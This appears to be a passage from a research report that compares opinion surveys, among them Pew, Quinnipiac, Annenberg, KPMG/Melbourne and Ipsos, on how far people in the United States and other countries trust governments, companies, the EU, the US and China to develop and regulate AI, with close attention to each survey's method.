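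The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the two surveys. Pew's figures are consistent with people trusting the government more when their own party runs it, but they can't confirm that explanation. The surveys were 18 months apart, and much else changed in between, including how many people used AI and what it could do. Some people may also have changed party, which would alter the figures for each party even if nobody had changed their mind about AI. The change of president could explain why the parties moved apart on companies only with a further assumption, such as that people came to associate AI companies with the new administration.

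The party figures also make the government's overall score harder to interpret. If confidence in "the U.S. government" is partly confidence in whoever holds office, it could change again after the next election even if the agencies that would write and enforce AI rules stay the same. A single leader in AI might hold its position through several elections.

#### Companies compared with the government

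Pew asked the same people about the government and companies, so differences in sampling can't explain why respondents had less confidence in the government. In 2026, the gap was eight points among all adults and about the same within each party. In 2024, it was three points overall, and Democrats had slightly less confidence in companies than in the government.

This doesn't mean that Americans would rather have companies than the government control AI, because respondents judged each institution on a different task and by a different standard. A respondent could doubt that Congress will ever pass a competent law and expect most companies to behave decently, while still wanting the government to have the final say over AI. The phrases "U.S. companies" and "develop and use" also cover hospital chains and supermarkets that use AI, as well as the few firms that build the most powerful systems.

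Since 67% and 59% add up to 126%, at least 26% of adults must have had little or no confidence in either institution. The true figure is probably higher, because people who distrust one large institution often distrust others.

### Has the government done enough?

Two other pollsters asked in 2026 whether the government had done enough to regulate AI, whereas Pew's question is about how well the government can regulate it.

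Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a telephone survey of 1,397 adults from March 19 to 23. It found that 13% thought the government was doing enough to regulate AI and 74% thought it was not, up from 69% in April 2025. If the earlier sample was about the same size, the margin of error on that five-point increase is around four points, so opinion probably moved a little toward wanting more regulation.

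The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center used a design better suited to measuring change. It surveyed a randomly recruited online panel from February 17 to March 20, 2026, and again from June 16 to July 19, and 1,241 people answered both times. The center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the share who thought the government had done too little rose from 65% to 68%. Among the people who answered twice, the rise was 3.4 points (95% interval −0.3 to +7.1), so it could be chance. Opposition to new data centers in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61% over the same four months, which shows that the panel could detect a large change in opinion.

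In the same weeks of early 2026, 74% of Quinnipiac's respondents said the government wasn't doing enough, and 65% of Annenberg's said it was doing too little. The answer options probably explain much of the gap. Quinnipiac asked people only whether or not the government was doing enough, while Annenberg offered "too little", "too much" and "about the right amount", which 26% chose. Someone who is mildly dissatisfied may say "not enough" when there are two choices and "about right" when there are three. The polls also differed in method, with Quinnipiac interviewing people by phone and Annenberg surveying a panel online.

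In both polls, most Democrats and a smaller majority of Republicans wanted the government to do more. The shares were 88% and 59% in Quinnipiac's poll, and 80% and 58% in Annenberg's June and July results.

In its first wave, Annenberg also asked whether the federal government or state governments should take the lead on regulating AI, and 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states and 33% were unsure. In the Pew survey that began the same day, which asked for a rating rather than a forced choice, 67% had little or no confidence in the federal government to regulate AI effectively. Some people must have chosen the federal government to lead while doubting that it would do the job well. They may have thought a national problem needed national rules, or had even less faith in the states.

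In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, 67% of adults disapproved of how Donald Trump was handling AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) also reports that few people thought either party had an advantage on the issue. Pew's figure for low confidence in the government is the same, 67%, but the AP-NORC figure measures disapproval of one politician. A science teacher in Utah quoted in the article disapproved of the president because he opposed regulating AI and she wanted the government to use its power over it.

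Americans may doubt that the government will regulate AI well, but about eight in ten adults in the same poll thought it was extremely or very important for the government to make sure AI stays under human control. Slightly fewer than half gave that much importance to competing with China.

### Trust in AI companies and their leaders

Among the questions about companies covered here, only Pew's, which asks about "U.S. companies", has comparable answers from two dates. Three other results, from late 2025 and 2026, are more specifically about the people and firms behind AI, and all three show lower trust.

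Anthropic paid for the largest survey, of nearly 52,000 Americans, in late 2025. In it, 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. A low score for Anthropic's own industry is less suspicious than a high one would have been, but the company had a commercial interest in the answer and chose what to ask and publish. The sample also came from an opt-in panel.

In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 5% of respondents thought AI development was being led by "people or organizations that represent your interests", 47% thought it wasn't, and 46% said they didn't know enough to say. Republicans were less likely than Democrats to say their interests weren't represented (35% compared with 54%), largely because more of them were unsure.

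People who felt they knew more about AI were more likely to have an opinion, and it was usually negative. Among those who said they knew a great deal about AI, 64% thought its leaders didn't represent their interests and 9% thought they did, compared with 29% and 1% among those who said they knew hardly anything. These figures don't prove that learning about AI lowers trust, since people who are already worried may read more about it. But they give AI companies little reason to hope that undecided people will trust them once they know more.

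The most negative result came from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a second release with the same title, dated September 30. In that poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies (45% had none at all and 29% had "not so much"). Another 21% had some trust and 3% had a lot.

The table compares the shares who gave a positive answer. For Pew and the September poll, that includes people who chose "some".

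| Poll | Date | Who the question was about | What they would do | Positive answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Late 2025 | AI companies | Make decisions about how AI is developed and used | 15 |
| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | U.S. companies | Develop and use AI responsibly | 33 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | March 2026 | Those leading AI development | Represent the respondent's interests | 5 |
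| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published September 2026 | Leaders of AI companies | No specific task | 24 |

Pew's 59% in February and Quinnipiac's 74% in September came from different questions, so the gap between them can't be read as a 15-point rise in distrust. Pew asked about confidence in companies in general, and Quinnipiac asked about trust in the leaders of AI companies. Many people feel differently about a company and the executives who run it. Pew also offered "not sure" as an answer, which 6% chose.

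The differences between the other figures probably have similar causes. Making decisions about AI is a larger power than developing and using it responsibly, so it makes sense that fewer people would trust companies with that power. Representing someone's interests is an even higher standard, because a company can behave responsibly and still put its shareholders first. Answers to different questions aren't comparable, even with a sample as large as Anthropic's.

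The same problem affects comparisons with 2018, when 44% of Americans had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in "tech companies" to develop AI in the public's interest. Pew's scale has five points instead of four, with "some" in the middle. If "some" counts as confidence, Pew's 2024 figure for companies was 32%, a fall of 12 points. If only the top two answers count, it was 8%, a fall of 36 points. Americans may well have lost confidence in technology companies since 2018, but these surveys can't establish by how much.

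Trust in AI companies may also have fallen since Pew's February 2026 survey. The poor result in the September poll makes that plausible, and 73% of Americans in that poll were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Pew could check this most simply by asking its 2024 question a third time.

In the September poll, 86% of Americans also supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed it. Quinnipiac's release doesn't specify who would write the standards. Respondents may have pictured a federal agency, a group of scientists or an international body, which the public trusts to very different degrees.

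## Confidence in universities, companies and governments across 47 countries

The Pew, Quinnipiac and Annenberg results above describe only Americans. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) compares answers to the same question from 48,340 people in 47 countries, including China, which Pew's 25-country survey left out. The University of Melbourne ran the survey online with the professional services firm KPMG between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, so the results are almost two years old.

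Respondents rated their confidence in each of five kinds of institution "to develop and use AI in the best interests of the public". These were their country's universities and research institutions, its healthcare institutions, its government, big technology companies, and commercial organizations such as retailers and banks. The scale ran from "very low" to "very high", with "moderate" in the middle.

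Gillespie and colleagues list the 2018 American survey, which also used the phrase "in the best interests of the public", among the surveys they drew on. The phrase "develop and use" combines two powers, as does Pew's wording on companies, so someone who would let a university build an AI system but not run it had to give one answer for both. Respondents had earlier read a definition of AI and everyday examples, such as spotting credit card fraud and helping to diagnose disease, so their answers concern the AI of 2024, not advanced AI.

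The survey research firm Dynata supplied the respondent panels. Each country's sample had between 1,001 and 1,098 people and matched official statistics on age, gender and region, with some exceptions. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about three points. The larger problem is that people who join online panels may not represent their country's population. In the survey, 87% of the Indian sample and 82% of the Egyptian sample had a university degree. The Chinese, Egyptian and Nigerian samples were also more urban than those countries' populations.

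The pattern of differences between countries held when Gillespie and colleagues accounted for age and education. But comparing graduates in one country with graduates in another doesn't capture the views of people who never go online, so the results for poorer countries mostly describe educated people with internet access.

KPMG and the university jointly funded the study, and KPMG staff sat on its advisory group. The university team led the design, analysis and reporting and says it worked independently. KPMG sells audits and advice on how organizations use AI, so it has an interest in findings that favor such services. Gillespie and colleagues report that 83% of people would be more willing to trust an AI system that had safeguards such as monitoring or human oversight. However, the safeguard closest to an auditor's business, checks by an independent third party, had the least support of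 the eight listed, at 74%.

### The five institutions

The table divides the countries into 30 advanced and 17 emerging economies, using the International Monetary Fund's classification, which counts China as emerging. "Low" combines the bottom two answers, and "high" combines the top two.

| Institution | Economies | Low (%) | Moderate (%) | High (%) | At least moderate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
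| Universities and research institutions | Advanced | 15 | 35 | 50 | 85 |
| | Emerging | 12 | 30 | 58 | 88 |
| Healthcare institutions | Advanced | 22 | 37 | 41 | 78 |
| | Emerging | 20 | 33 | 47 | 80 |
| Big technology companies | Advanced | 36 | 34 | 30 | 64 |
| | Emerging | 16 | 29 | 55 | 84 |
| Commercial organizations | Advanced | 40 | 37 | 23 | 60 |
| | Emerging | 25 | 36 | 39 | 75 |
| National government | Advanced | 42 | 32 | 26 | 58 |
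| | Emerging | 35 | 26 | 39 | 65 |

(The report's text gives a range of 78% to 88% for universities and healthcare institutions together, which is easy to mistake for the universities' own figures.)

Universities came first in both groups, as they had among Americans in 2018. Their small role in controlling AI may have raised their ratings, and the same may be true of the scientific bodies that AI researchers rated highly in 2019.

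The gap between emerging and advanced economies was widest for big technology companies, in which 84% of people in emerging economies and 64% in advanced ones had at least moderate confidence. The share was above 90% in China, Nigeria, India, Egypt and Saudi Arabia. It was 60% in France, 46% in New Zealand, and between those figures in Britain, the United States and four other advanced economies.

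The category covers very different companies, including Apple, Meta, Google, Huawei, OpenAI and Tencent, which Gillespie and colleagues give as examples. A respondent in Shenzhen may have been thinking of Tencent and one in Toronto of Meta, so the high Chinese figure is weak evidence of how China's public would react if a Californian company pulled far ahead. Likewise, New Zealand's figure is weak evidence of how its public would react if a Chinese company did.

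As with Pew's median, each country counts about equally in these averages, whatever its population.

### Where to draw the line

In advanced economies, 42% of people had low confidence in their government to develop and use AI, 32% had moderate confidence and 26% had high confidence. Newspapers could report these results accurately and still leave readers with quite different impressions. They could report that most people (the 58% with moderate or high confidence) have confidence in their government, that only about one in four has high confidence, or that the share with low confidence is 16 points larger than the share with high confidence.

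The answer depends on how to interpret the 32% in the middle, because "moderate confidence" is ambiguous. Moderate confidence may be enough for a government that uses AI to answer tax questions. For one that could set the terms for everyone else, the 26% seems more relevant, though the survey can't show that because it depends on a judgment about the stakes.

Some of the people in the middle may have had no opinion, since someone who has never thought about how the health ministry uses AI may pick the middle of the scale. Unlike the 2018 American results, these include no "I don't know" share, and the three shares add up to 100%. Gillespie and colleagues left out "don't know" answers when fewer than 5% of people gave them, so either that few did here or the question didn't offer the option.

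The ranking also depends on the threshold. In advanced economies, commercial organizations lead governments when moderate confidence counts (60% to 58%), but governments lead when only high confidence does (26% to 23%). In emerging economies, governments trail commercial organizations by ten points on the first measure and tie with them at 39% on the second. In both groups, fewer people have moderate confidence in governments than in commercial organizations, so governments seem to divide opinion more. A single percentage for "trust" would hide this difference.

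### Governments from country to country

In 13 countries, at least half of respondents had low confidence in their own government to develop and use AI in the public's interest. The shares ranged from 50% to 67% across Argentina, Italy, Spain, Ireland, Japan, the United States, Colombia, Hungary, Slovenia, Romania, Greece, the Czech Republic and Slovakia. Confidence was highest in Norway, Singapore, India, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and China, where between 65% and 90% had at least moderate confidence.

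Across the 47 countries, the share of people with at least moderate confidence in their government ranges from about a third to nine in ten. The averages for advanced and emerging economies differ by only seven points, so a country's wealth is a weak predictor of confidence in its government. Argentina and Romania are emerging economies near the bottom, and Norway and Singapore are advanced economies near the top.

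Some of the highest figures come from countries where it can be risky to criticize the government, so people there may be less candid. The figures may also reflect people's views on courts, taxes and corruption as much as their views on AI. Gillespie and colleagues didn't ask how much people trust their government in general, so their data can't separate that from trust in its handling of AI.

The American result is consistent with a Pew survey from a few months earlier, in which most adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. Both surveys predate the change of president in January 2025. The party that was less confident on Pew's question has since become the more confident one, so the people with low confidence now are probably not the same people.

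### Who should regulate AI

Gillespie and colleagues also asked who should regulate AI. Respondents rated how much they agreed with each of five options, so they could agree with all of them.

| AI systems should be regulated by | Agree (%) | Neutral (%) | Disagree (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| International law and regulation | 76 | 15 | 9 |
| Industry, government and existing regulators together | 71 | 17 | 12 |
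| The government and/or existing regulators | 69 | 17 | 14 |
| Industry that uses or develops AI | 65 | 17 | 18 |
| A dedicated, independent AI regulator | 64 | 21 | 15 |

International law was the most popular option in most countries, with support ranging from 60% to 86%. This is the survey's most encouraging finding for people who want AI governed internationally, but it has several weaknesses.

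The five shares in favor add up to 345%, so respondents agreed with between three and four of the options on average. At least 41% must have agreed with both international law and regulation by industry. The answers show that people would welcome international rules alongside other forms of regulation, but not that they would accept them in place of national rules or want their government to obey an international rule it disliked.

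People may also agree with statements like these easily. In India, only 48% said that AI regulation was needed at all, the lowest share of any country surveyed, yet at least 60% agreed that international law should regulate AI. Perhaps some of them meant that international law would be a good way to regulate AI if it has to be regulated.

Each respondent answered questions about one of four topics, chosen at random: AI that generates text and images, AI that helps doctors, AI that helps managers hire and promote, or AI in general. The 76% combines views on hiring software with views on chatbots. None of the four topics was AI that outperforms people at nearly everything, and support for international control of such systems could be higher or lower.

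Support for international law also differs from trust in an international body, since a treaty could leave all enforcement to national agencies. Americans' low confidence in the United Nations in 2018 is compatible with broad support for international rules, because people may like common rules but doubt the organization that might administer them.

#### Laws that few people had heard of

Most respondents (83%) knew of no law, regulation or government policy that applied to AI in their country. The share who knew of one ranged from 5% in the Czech Republic to 49% in China. Respondents in European Union countries were no better informed than those in other advanced economies, although the EU's AI Act had entered into force in August 2024. Its first obligations didn't apply until February 2025, just after the survey ended.

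Across all countries, 43% of respondents thought existing rules and safeguards were adequate to make AI safe. Only 17% knew of any rules, so at least a quarter of all respondents considered the safeguards adequate without knowing of any. In the Czech Republic, 36% considered them adequate, seven times the share who had heard of any.

These answers probably reflect a general sense of whether the authorities have things under control. It varied widely between countries, with 73% of Indians and 29% of Americans calling the safeguards adequate. This general sense is arguably closer to descriptive legitimacy than a careful verdict on the AI Act would be, because people accept most authorities without reading their rules. But opinions based on so little knowledge could change quickly after a scandal.

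### Confidence in institutions and trust in AI systems

Gillespie and colleagues also tested whether people who have confidence in institutions are more likely to trust AI systems. They measured trust by asking, for example, how willing people were to rely on information from an AI system or share information with it. These questions measure trust in the system, not in whoever controls it.

They used structural equation modeling, a statistical method that estimates several relationships at once. Their model predicts each person's trust in AI systems from four things:

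- an institutional factor, which combines confidence in the five kinds of institution with the belief that current laws and safeguards are sufficient
- the benefits people expect from AI
- their knowledge of AI
- their concern about its risks

The institutional factor had by far the strongest link to trust, with a coefficient of 0.62, compared with 0.23 for expected benefits, 0.11 for knowledge and −0.08 for concern about risks. These coefficients are standardized, so they are expressed in standard deviations, a measure of how spread out people's answers are. If two people expect the same benefits, know equally much about AI and are equally concerned about its risks, but differ by one standard deviation on the institutional factor, the model predicts that their trust in AI systems will differ by 0.62 standard deviations. Together, the predictors account for 79% of the variation in trust.

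The 0.62 figure is for a factor that includes beliefs about the law as well as confidence in companies and governments, so it does not isolate the effect of that confidence. Separately, trust in AI systems had a correlation of 0.67 with the belief that safeguards are adequate and 0.54 with confidence in the institutions.

The model doesn't show that either factor causes trust. Each person answered once, and the researchers chose the direction of the arrows from theory. The influence could run the other way, since someone who finds a chatbot useful may come to think better of the company that made it and assume that the law is adequate. Confidence and trust could also both reflect a general tendency to be trusting or to choose high numbers on any scale. The model also pools all 47 countries, and people in India and Nigeria gave higher scores than people in Finland on most of these questions.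 Such differences would link confidence and trust across the whole sample even if neither affected the other within any country.

Gillespie and colleagues write in their appendix that causality "cannot and should not be inferred" from these data. In the main text they are less careful and call institutional factors the strongest "drivers" of trust.

Some of the same questions had been asked in 17 countries in late 2022. Between then and late 2024, the average rating of legal safeguards stayed at 4.0 on a seven-point scale, while willingness to rely on AI systems fell from 4.3 to 4.0. In Germany both fell, as one would expect if safeguards produced trust. In South Korea, the rating of safeguards rose from 3.4 to 4.0 but willingness to rely on AI didn't change, and in Japan the rating of safeguards rose slightly while willingness to rely on AI fell from 4.0 to 3.3. Different people answered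 each time and many other things changed, so these averages don't refute the idea that safeguards produce trust, but they suggest that a government can't count on winning trust in AI by passing a law.

Across the 47 countries, confidence in institutions had a correlation of 0.52 with acceptance of AI systems. This appears to conflict with the 2018 American survey, in which trust in various actors did not predict support for developing AI. However, the American analysis compared people within a single country, which removes differences between countries, a large source of correlation. Accepting a hospital's diagnostic software also differs from supporting the development of AI. Researchers could test the link between confidence and acceptance directly by interviewing the same people before and after a major AI law took effect, or by telling a random half of respondents about a new regulator.

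### Defense organizations in the earlier surveys

The 2024 survey was the fourth in a series. It left out some institutions that the earlier surveys had asked about, most importantly defense organizations.

For the first survey, reported in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Lockey, Gillespie and Curtis (2020) questioned 2,575 Australians in June and July 2020. KPMG was already a partner, then with the University of Queensland. Australians had the most confidence in universities and research institutions and in defense organizations, with 51% to 55% having high or complete confidence in them to develop and use AI, compared with 24% for commercial organizations. The gap may exist because 76% believed that commercial organizations innovate with AI for financial gain rather than for the good of society.

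Lockey and colleagues also asked about regulating and governing AI, and confidence was lower for every type of organization. It was 45% to 46% for universities and defense organizations and 19% for commercial organizations. Americans made a similar distinction between developing and managing AI in 2018.

The 2022 survey covered more than 17,000 people in 17 countries, including China, India, Brazil and the United States, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. According to University of Queensland and KPMG's *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (a summary with the same title as the Australian report), people again had the most confidence in universities, research institutions and defense organizations, at 76% to 82%. About a third had low or no confidence in governments and in commercial organizations.

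The rise from 51–55% in 2020 to 76–82% in 2022 isn't evidence that people came to trust these institutions more, because the 2020 figure counts only high and complete confidence, while the 2022 figure almost certainly includes moderate confidence too and covers 16 more countries. In the five countries with data from both periods, the University of Queensland and KPMG report no change in confidence in institutions to develop, use and govern AI. The scale's labels had changed again by 2024, with "very high" replacing "complete" at the top, so the later figures aren't strictly comparable either.

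The results for defense organizations match the American public's high rating of the military in 2018 and are far above the low scores AI researchers gave in 2019. As in the United States, they may reflect people's general regard for their armed forces more than anything about AI.

The 2024 survey didn't ask about defense organizations, so the series has no figure for them from after the release of ChatGPT. It also didn't ask about foreign governments or about international bodies such as the United Nations, which earlier surveys had included. The highest figure for governments, nine in ten, therefore measures citizens' confidence in their own government, and those citizens are a small part of the people a single leader would affect.

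## Trust in the United States, China and the European Union to regulate AI

The best evidence on how people in other countries see the powers most likely to lead on AI alone comes from Pew's 25-country survey, reported by Poushter and colleagues. Between January and April 2025, interviewers asked people whether they trusted their own country, the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI.

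Respondents rated how much they trusted the United States, China and the European Union "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively". The options were a lot of trust, some trust, not too much trust, no trust at all and not sure. Below, "trust" combines the first two answers and "distrust" the next two.

Besides Pew's American panel, the survey covered 28,333 adults in 24 other countries. Interviewers telephoned people in 13 countries, most of them wealthy, and met people in person in ten others, including India, Nigeria and Brazil. The in-person interviews included people who never go online, whom Gillespie and colleagues' online survey missed. A typical country had about 1,200 respondents, which gives a margin of error of roughly three percentage points before weighting.

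### The medians

The table gives medians across the 25 countries. The last two columns, calculated from Pew's country figures, separate the strongest answers from the moderate ones.

| Rated on regulating AI | Trust (%) | Distrust (%) | Not sure (%) | A lot of trust (%) | No trust at all (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own country | 55 | 32 | 12 | 17 | 10 |
| European Union | 53 | 34 | 15 | 12 | 12 |
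| United States | 37 | 48 | 11 | 10 | 19 |
| China | 27 | 60 | 13 | 8 | 34 |

In the typical country, more people trusted than distrusted their own country and the EU to regulate AI. The reverse was true for the United States and China. Few people had a lot of trust in any of the four. The share with no trust at all varied much more, and its median was nearly twice as high for China as for the United States.

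Nine of the 25 countries belong to the EU and one is the United States, so some respondents were rating the EU or the United States as their own citizens. In the other 15 countries, a median of 53% trusted the EU, 41% the United States and 32% China. The order is the same as across all 25 countries, so the EU's lead doesn't depend on ratings from its own citizens.

The EU's lead over the United States depends on giving each country equal weight. If countries were weighted by population, India would make up about two-fifths of the total, and 64% of Indians trusted the United States while 44% trusted the EU. The average would then be roughly 52% for the United States and 47% for the EU.

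### The range between countries

The table shows the share of people who trusted each actor in 16 of the 25 countries, ordered by trust in their own country.

| Respondents in | Own country (%) | EU (%) | United States (%) | China (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 89 | 44 | 64 | 27 |
| Indonesia | 74 | 58 | 54 | 64 |
| Israel | 72 | 54 | 70 | 22 |
| Germany | 70 | 71 | 33 | 23 |
| South Africa | 64 | 42 | 50 | 57 |
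| Turkey | 60 | 36 | 23 | 32 |
| Hungary | 56 | 56 | 56 | 43 |
| South Korea | 55 | 53 | 58 | 21 |
| Kenya | 54 | 58 | 62 | 61 |
| Mexico | 50 | 35 | 24 | 38 |
| France | 47 | 47 | 21 | 17 |
| Nigeria | 46 | 72 | 79 | 79 |
| United States | 44 | 43 | 44 | 13 |
| Japan | 41 | 43 | 41 | 7 |
| Argentina | 33 | 31 | 35 | 39 |
| Greece | 22 | 38 | 37 | 34 |

The share of people who trusted their own country to regulate AI ranged from 89% in India, where 71% had a lot of trust, to 22% in Greece. Greeks, Nigerians and Kenyans trusted each of the United States, China and the European Union more than their own country.

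At least half of respondents trusted the United States to regulate AI in eight countries: Nigeria, Israel, India, Kenya, South Korea, Hungary, Indonesia and South Africa. In Japan, 41% trusted it, 32% distrusted it and 27% were unsure. In 15 other countries, more people distrusted the United States than trusted it, and distrust was highest in France (71%), Australia (67%) and Turkey (66%). Among Americans, 44% trusted their own country and 47% distrusted it.

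People clearly leaned towards trusting China to regulate AI only in Nigeria, Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa. Argentina was split, at 39% to 37%. Distrust reached 82% in Australia and 76% in the United States, and about half of people in each of those two countries had no trust in China at all.

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, describes trust in China's government as consistently the lowest across countries. China did have the lowest median, but in Indonesia, South Africa, Mexico and Argentina, more people trusted China than trusted either the United States or the EU. In Nigeria, 79% trusted China and 79% trusted the United States, and the two shares were nearly equal in Kenya, so people in these two countries do not seem to have been taking sides between the two powers.

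Trust in the EU was highest in Nigeria and Germany and lowest in Brazil, at 26%. In most EU member countries, people trusted the EU about as much as their own country, or more. The main exception was Poland, where 53% trusted their own country and 44% trusted the EU.

### What moves the answers

Trust in each power to regulate AI varied widely with people's general opinion of that power. In every country outside the United States, people who viewed the United States favorably were more likely to trust it to regulate AI than people who viewed it unfavorably. In Turkey, 57% of those with a favorable view trusted it, compared with 12% of those with an unfavorable view. Turks were also divided over China (55% compared with 21%), as were Poles over the EU (61% compared with 17%).

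In 15 countries, people on the ideological right trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively more than people on the left did. In Australia, 53% of those on the right trusted it, compared with 15% of those on the left. In Turkey, the left trusted it more. In the United States, 54% of Republicans trusted their own country, compared with 36% of Democrats. Pew's February 2026 survey also found more trust among members of the president's party.

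In Europe, supporters of right-wing populist parties tended to trust the EU less and the United States more. Among Germans with a favorable view of the Alternative for Germany (AfD), 43% trusted the EU to regulate AI, compared with 78% of those with an unfavorable view. The AfD is critical of the EU in general, so the gap probably has little to do with the details of European AI law.

In most countries, supporters of the governing party were more likely than others to trust their own country to regulate AI. The 55% median for trust in one's own country therefore partly reflects how many people liked their government in spring 2025.

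Age made the most difference to ratings of China. In 19 countries, adults under 35 trusted China more than adults aged 50 or older did. In Spain, 54% of the younger group trusted it, compared with 21% of the older group. Some of the gap exists because older people were more likely to say they were unsure. Younger people were also more likely to trust the United States in ten countries, including Nigeria. One survey can't show whether today's young people will stay friendlier to China or change their minds as they age.

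People who were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life tended to have more trust in their own country, the United States, China and the European Union to regulate it. In Greece, 51% of the excited group trusted their own country, compared with 16% of the concerned group. Excited Brazilians were more likely than concerned Brazilians to trust the United States (58% compared with 30%), and excited Mexicans were more likely than concerned Mexicans to trust China (56% compared with 32%). Excitement therefore helps explain why trust is generally higher in some countries, but it explains less about why people there prefer one power to another.

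### A view of AI regulation or a view of the country?

These patterns suggest that many respondents were rating the country more than its handling of AI. Figures on awareness of AI support this reading. In Kenya, only 48% had heard or read anything about AI before the interview, yet 80% said whether they trusted the United States to regulate it. About a third of Kenyans must therefore have rated the United States after first hearing of AI from a one-sentence definition earlier in the interview. In India, 46% had heard of AI and 93% gave an opinion on their own country, so nearly half of Indian adults must have rated India after the same brief introduction to AI.

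These answers, like people's opinions of AI laws they had never heard of, probably reflect a government's general record on matters such as elections, medicines or war.

General opinion of a country can't fully explain whether people trust it to regulate AI. Among Turks who liked the United States, 43% did not say they trusted it to do so. They may have doubted its approach to AI in particular, or been unsure about it.

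In the 20 countries that Pew surveys every year, people were less likely to trust the United States or China to regulate AI than to view it favorably. *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (Schulman, Silver and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median share with a favorable view in 2025 was 48% for the United States and 38% for China. The median shares that trusted each to regulate AI were 35% and 28%. Part of the difference may come from the "not sure" option, and the rest could be caution about AI or a higher standard for trusting a country than for liking it.

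Pew's wording also encouraged respondents to judge each country as a whole, because it named "the United States" and "China" rather than their governments or regulators. In March 2025, 44% of Americans had a lot of or some trust in "the United States" to regulate AI effectively. In February 2026, when Pew asked about confidence in "the U.S. government" and used a different scale, only 25% had at least some confidence. Opinion may have worsened over those 11 months, but people may also rate a country more favorably than its federal government because the country includes its courts, scientists and states.

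Pew's question probably measures general trust in a power, adjusted somewhat for what people think about AI, so it is a weak guide to support for particular AI laws. It may be a better guide to how people would react to a single dominant power, because they would judge that power on its whole record.

### The reversal in opinion of the United States and China

If these answers depend on people's general opinion of each country, Pew's 2025 figures for the United States and China may already be out of date. Schulman and colleagues report a survey of 42,151 people in 36 countries, conducted between February and May 2026. In the 20 countries surveyed every year, the median share with a favorable view of the United States fell from 48% in 2025 to 36% in 2026, while the median for China rose from 38% to 46%. In 2023, the medians were 58% for the United States and 32% for China.

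In a companion report, Pew Research Center (2026) found that people in 25 of the 36 countries now view China more positively than the United States. In 22 countries, more people had confidence in Xi Jinping than in Donald Trump to do the right thing in world affairs.

Pew Research Center's *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally* (2026) lists six countries where favorable views of the United States dropped by at least ten percentage points in a year. Four of them, Indonesia, Nigeria, South Africa and South Korea, are among the eight countries where at least half of people had trusted the United States to regulate AI.

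The effect of these shifts in favorability on AI trust can be roughly estimated by assuming that the gap in trust between people with favorable and unfavorable views of each power was as wide in all 20 countries as in Turkey, where it was 45 points for the United States and 34 for China. The fall in favorable views of the United States would then have lowered trust in it on AI by about five points, from 35% to 30%. The rise in favorable views of China would have raised trust in China by about three points, from 28% to 31%, leaving the two about level.

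The true shift could be smaller, because Poushter and colleagues chose Turkey as an example and the typical gap is probably narrower. The calculation also assumes that people who like or dislike each country view its handling of AI the same way they did before. The calculation suggests that the American lead on this question has shrunk and may have disappeared, but not that China has moved far ahead.

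The 2026 survey also covered whether governments respect the personal freedoms of their own people, which bears more directly on how a dominant power might behave. A median of 39% across the 36 countries thought the U.S. government did, compared with 26% for China's. The U.S. lead was much smaller than before. In Sweden, the share who thought the U.S. government respected those freedoms fell from 61% in 2021 to 27% in 2026.

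In 17 middle-income countries, a median of 75% said the United States interferes in the affairs of other countries a great deal or a fair amount, and 45% said the same of China. Among South Africans, 64% thought China considers the interests of countries like theirs when making international policy, and 42% thought the United States does. People who expect a country to interfere or to ignore their interests have reason to worry about it leading in advanced AI, though Pew didn't ask them about this.

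### How people rate their own governments

Ipsos, a market research company, runs a yearly international survey called the AI Monitor. In 2025 it added a question asking people whether they agreed that they trusted their country's government "to regulate AI responsibly". Ipsos (2025) surveyed 23,216 adults under 75 online, in 30 countries, between March 21 and April 4.

On average, 54% agreed and 37% disagreed. Agreement was highest in Singapore (81%), Indonesia (76%) and Malaysia (73%), and lowest in the United States, where 31% agreed and 58% disagreed.

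The Ipsos average of 54% is almost the same as Pew's median of 55% for trust in one's own country, and the two surveys overlapped in time. However, their results for individual countries are often far apart, so the similar overall figures do not mean that the surveys confirm each other.

| Country | Ipsos: trust the government to regulate AI responsibly (%) | Pew: trust own country to regulate AI effectively (%) |
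|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 76 | 74 |
| Mexico | 67 | 50 |
| India | 65 | 89 |
| Argentina | 61 | 33 |
| Spain | 55 | 55 |
| Germany | 49 | 70 |
| Canada | 40 | 64 |
| Hungary | 33 | 56 |
| Japan | 32 | 41 |
| United States | 31 | 44 |

Across the 21 countries in both surveys, the correlation between the results is only about 0.3, so a country's rank in one survey is a poor predictor of its rank in the other. Argentina is near the bottom of Pew's list but in the upper half of Ipsos's.

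Several differences in method probably contributed to the gaps between the Ipsos and Pew results. Ipsos named the government while Pew named the country, which may explain why Ipsos found less trust among people in Canada, Germany and most other wealthy countries. Ipsos also had people react to a positive statement, which can invite agreement. In Argentina, Brazil and Mexico, Ipsos found more trust than Pew did. Pew interviewed people there in person, while Ipsos's online sample may have leaned towards better-educated city dwellers.

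Results that appear in both surveys deserve more weight. In both, Indonesians had high trust in their own authorities, while Japanese and Americans had fairly low trust. The United States ranked last of 30 countries in the Ipsos survey and sixth from last of 25 in Pew's, so the government of one of the most likely single leaders in AI is less trusted at home than most governments are.

Ipsos suggests that low trust in the U.S. government could explain some of Americans' nervousness about AI products, which 64% reported. This explanation doesn't fit other countries well. In Japan, only 32% trusted the government to regulate AI responsibly, yet 29% were nervous, the lowest share of any country. In India, 65% trusted the government and 65% were nervous.

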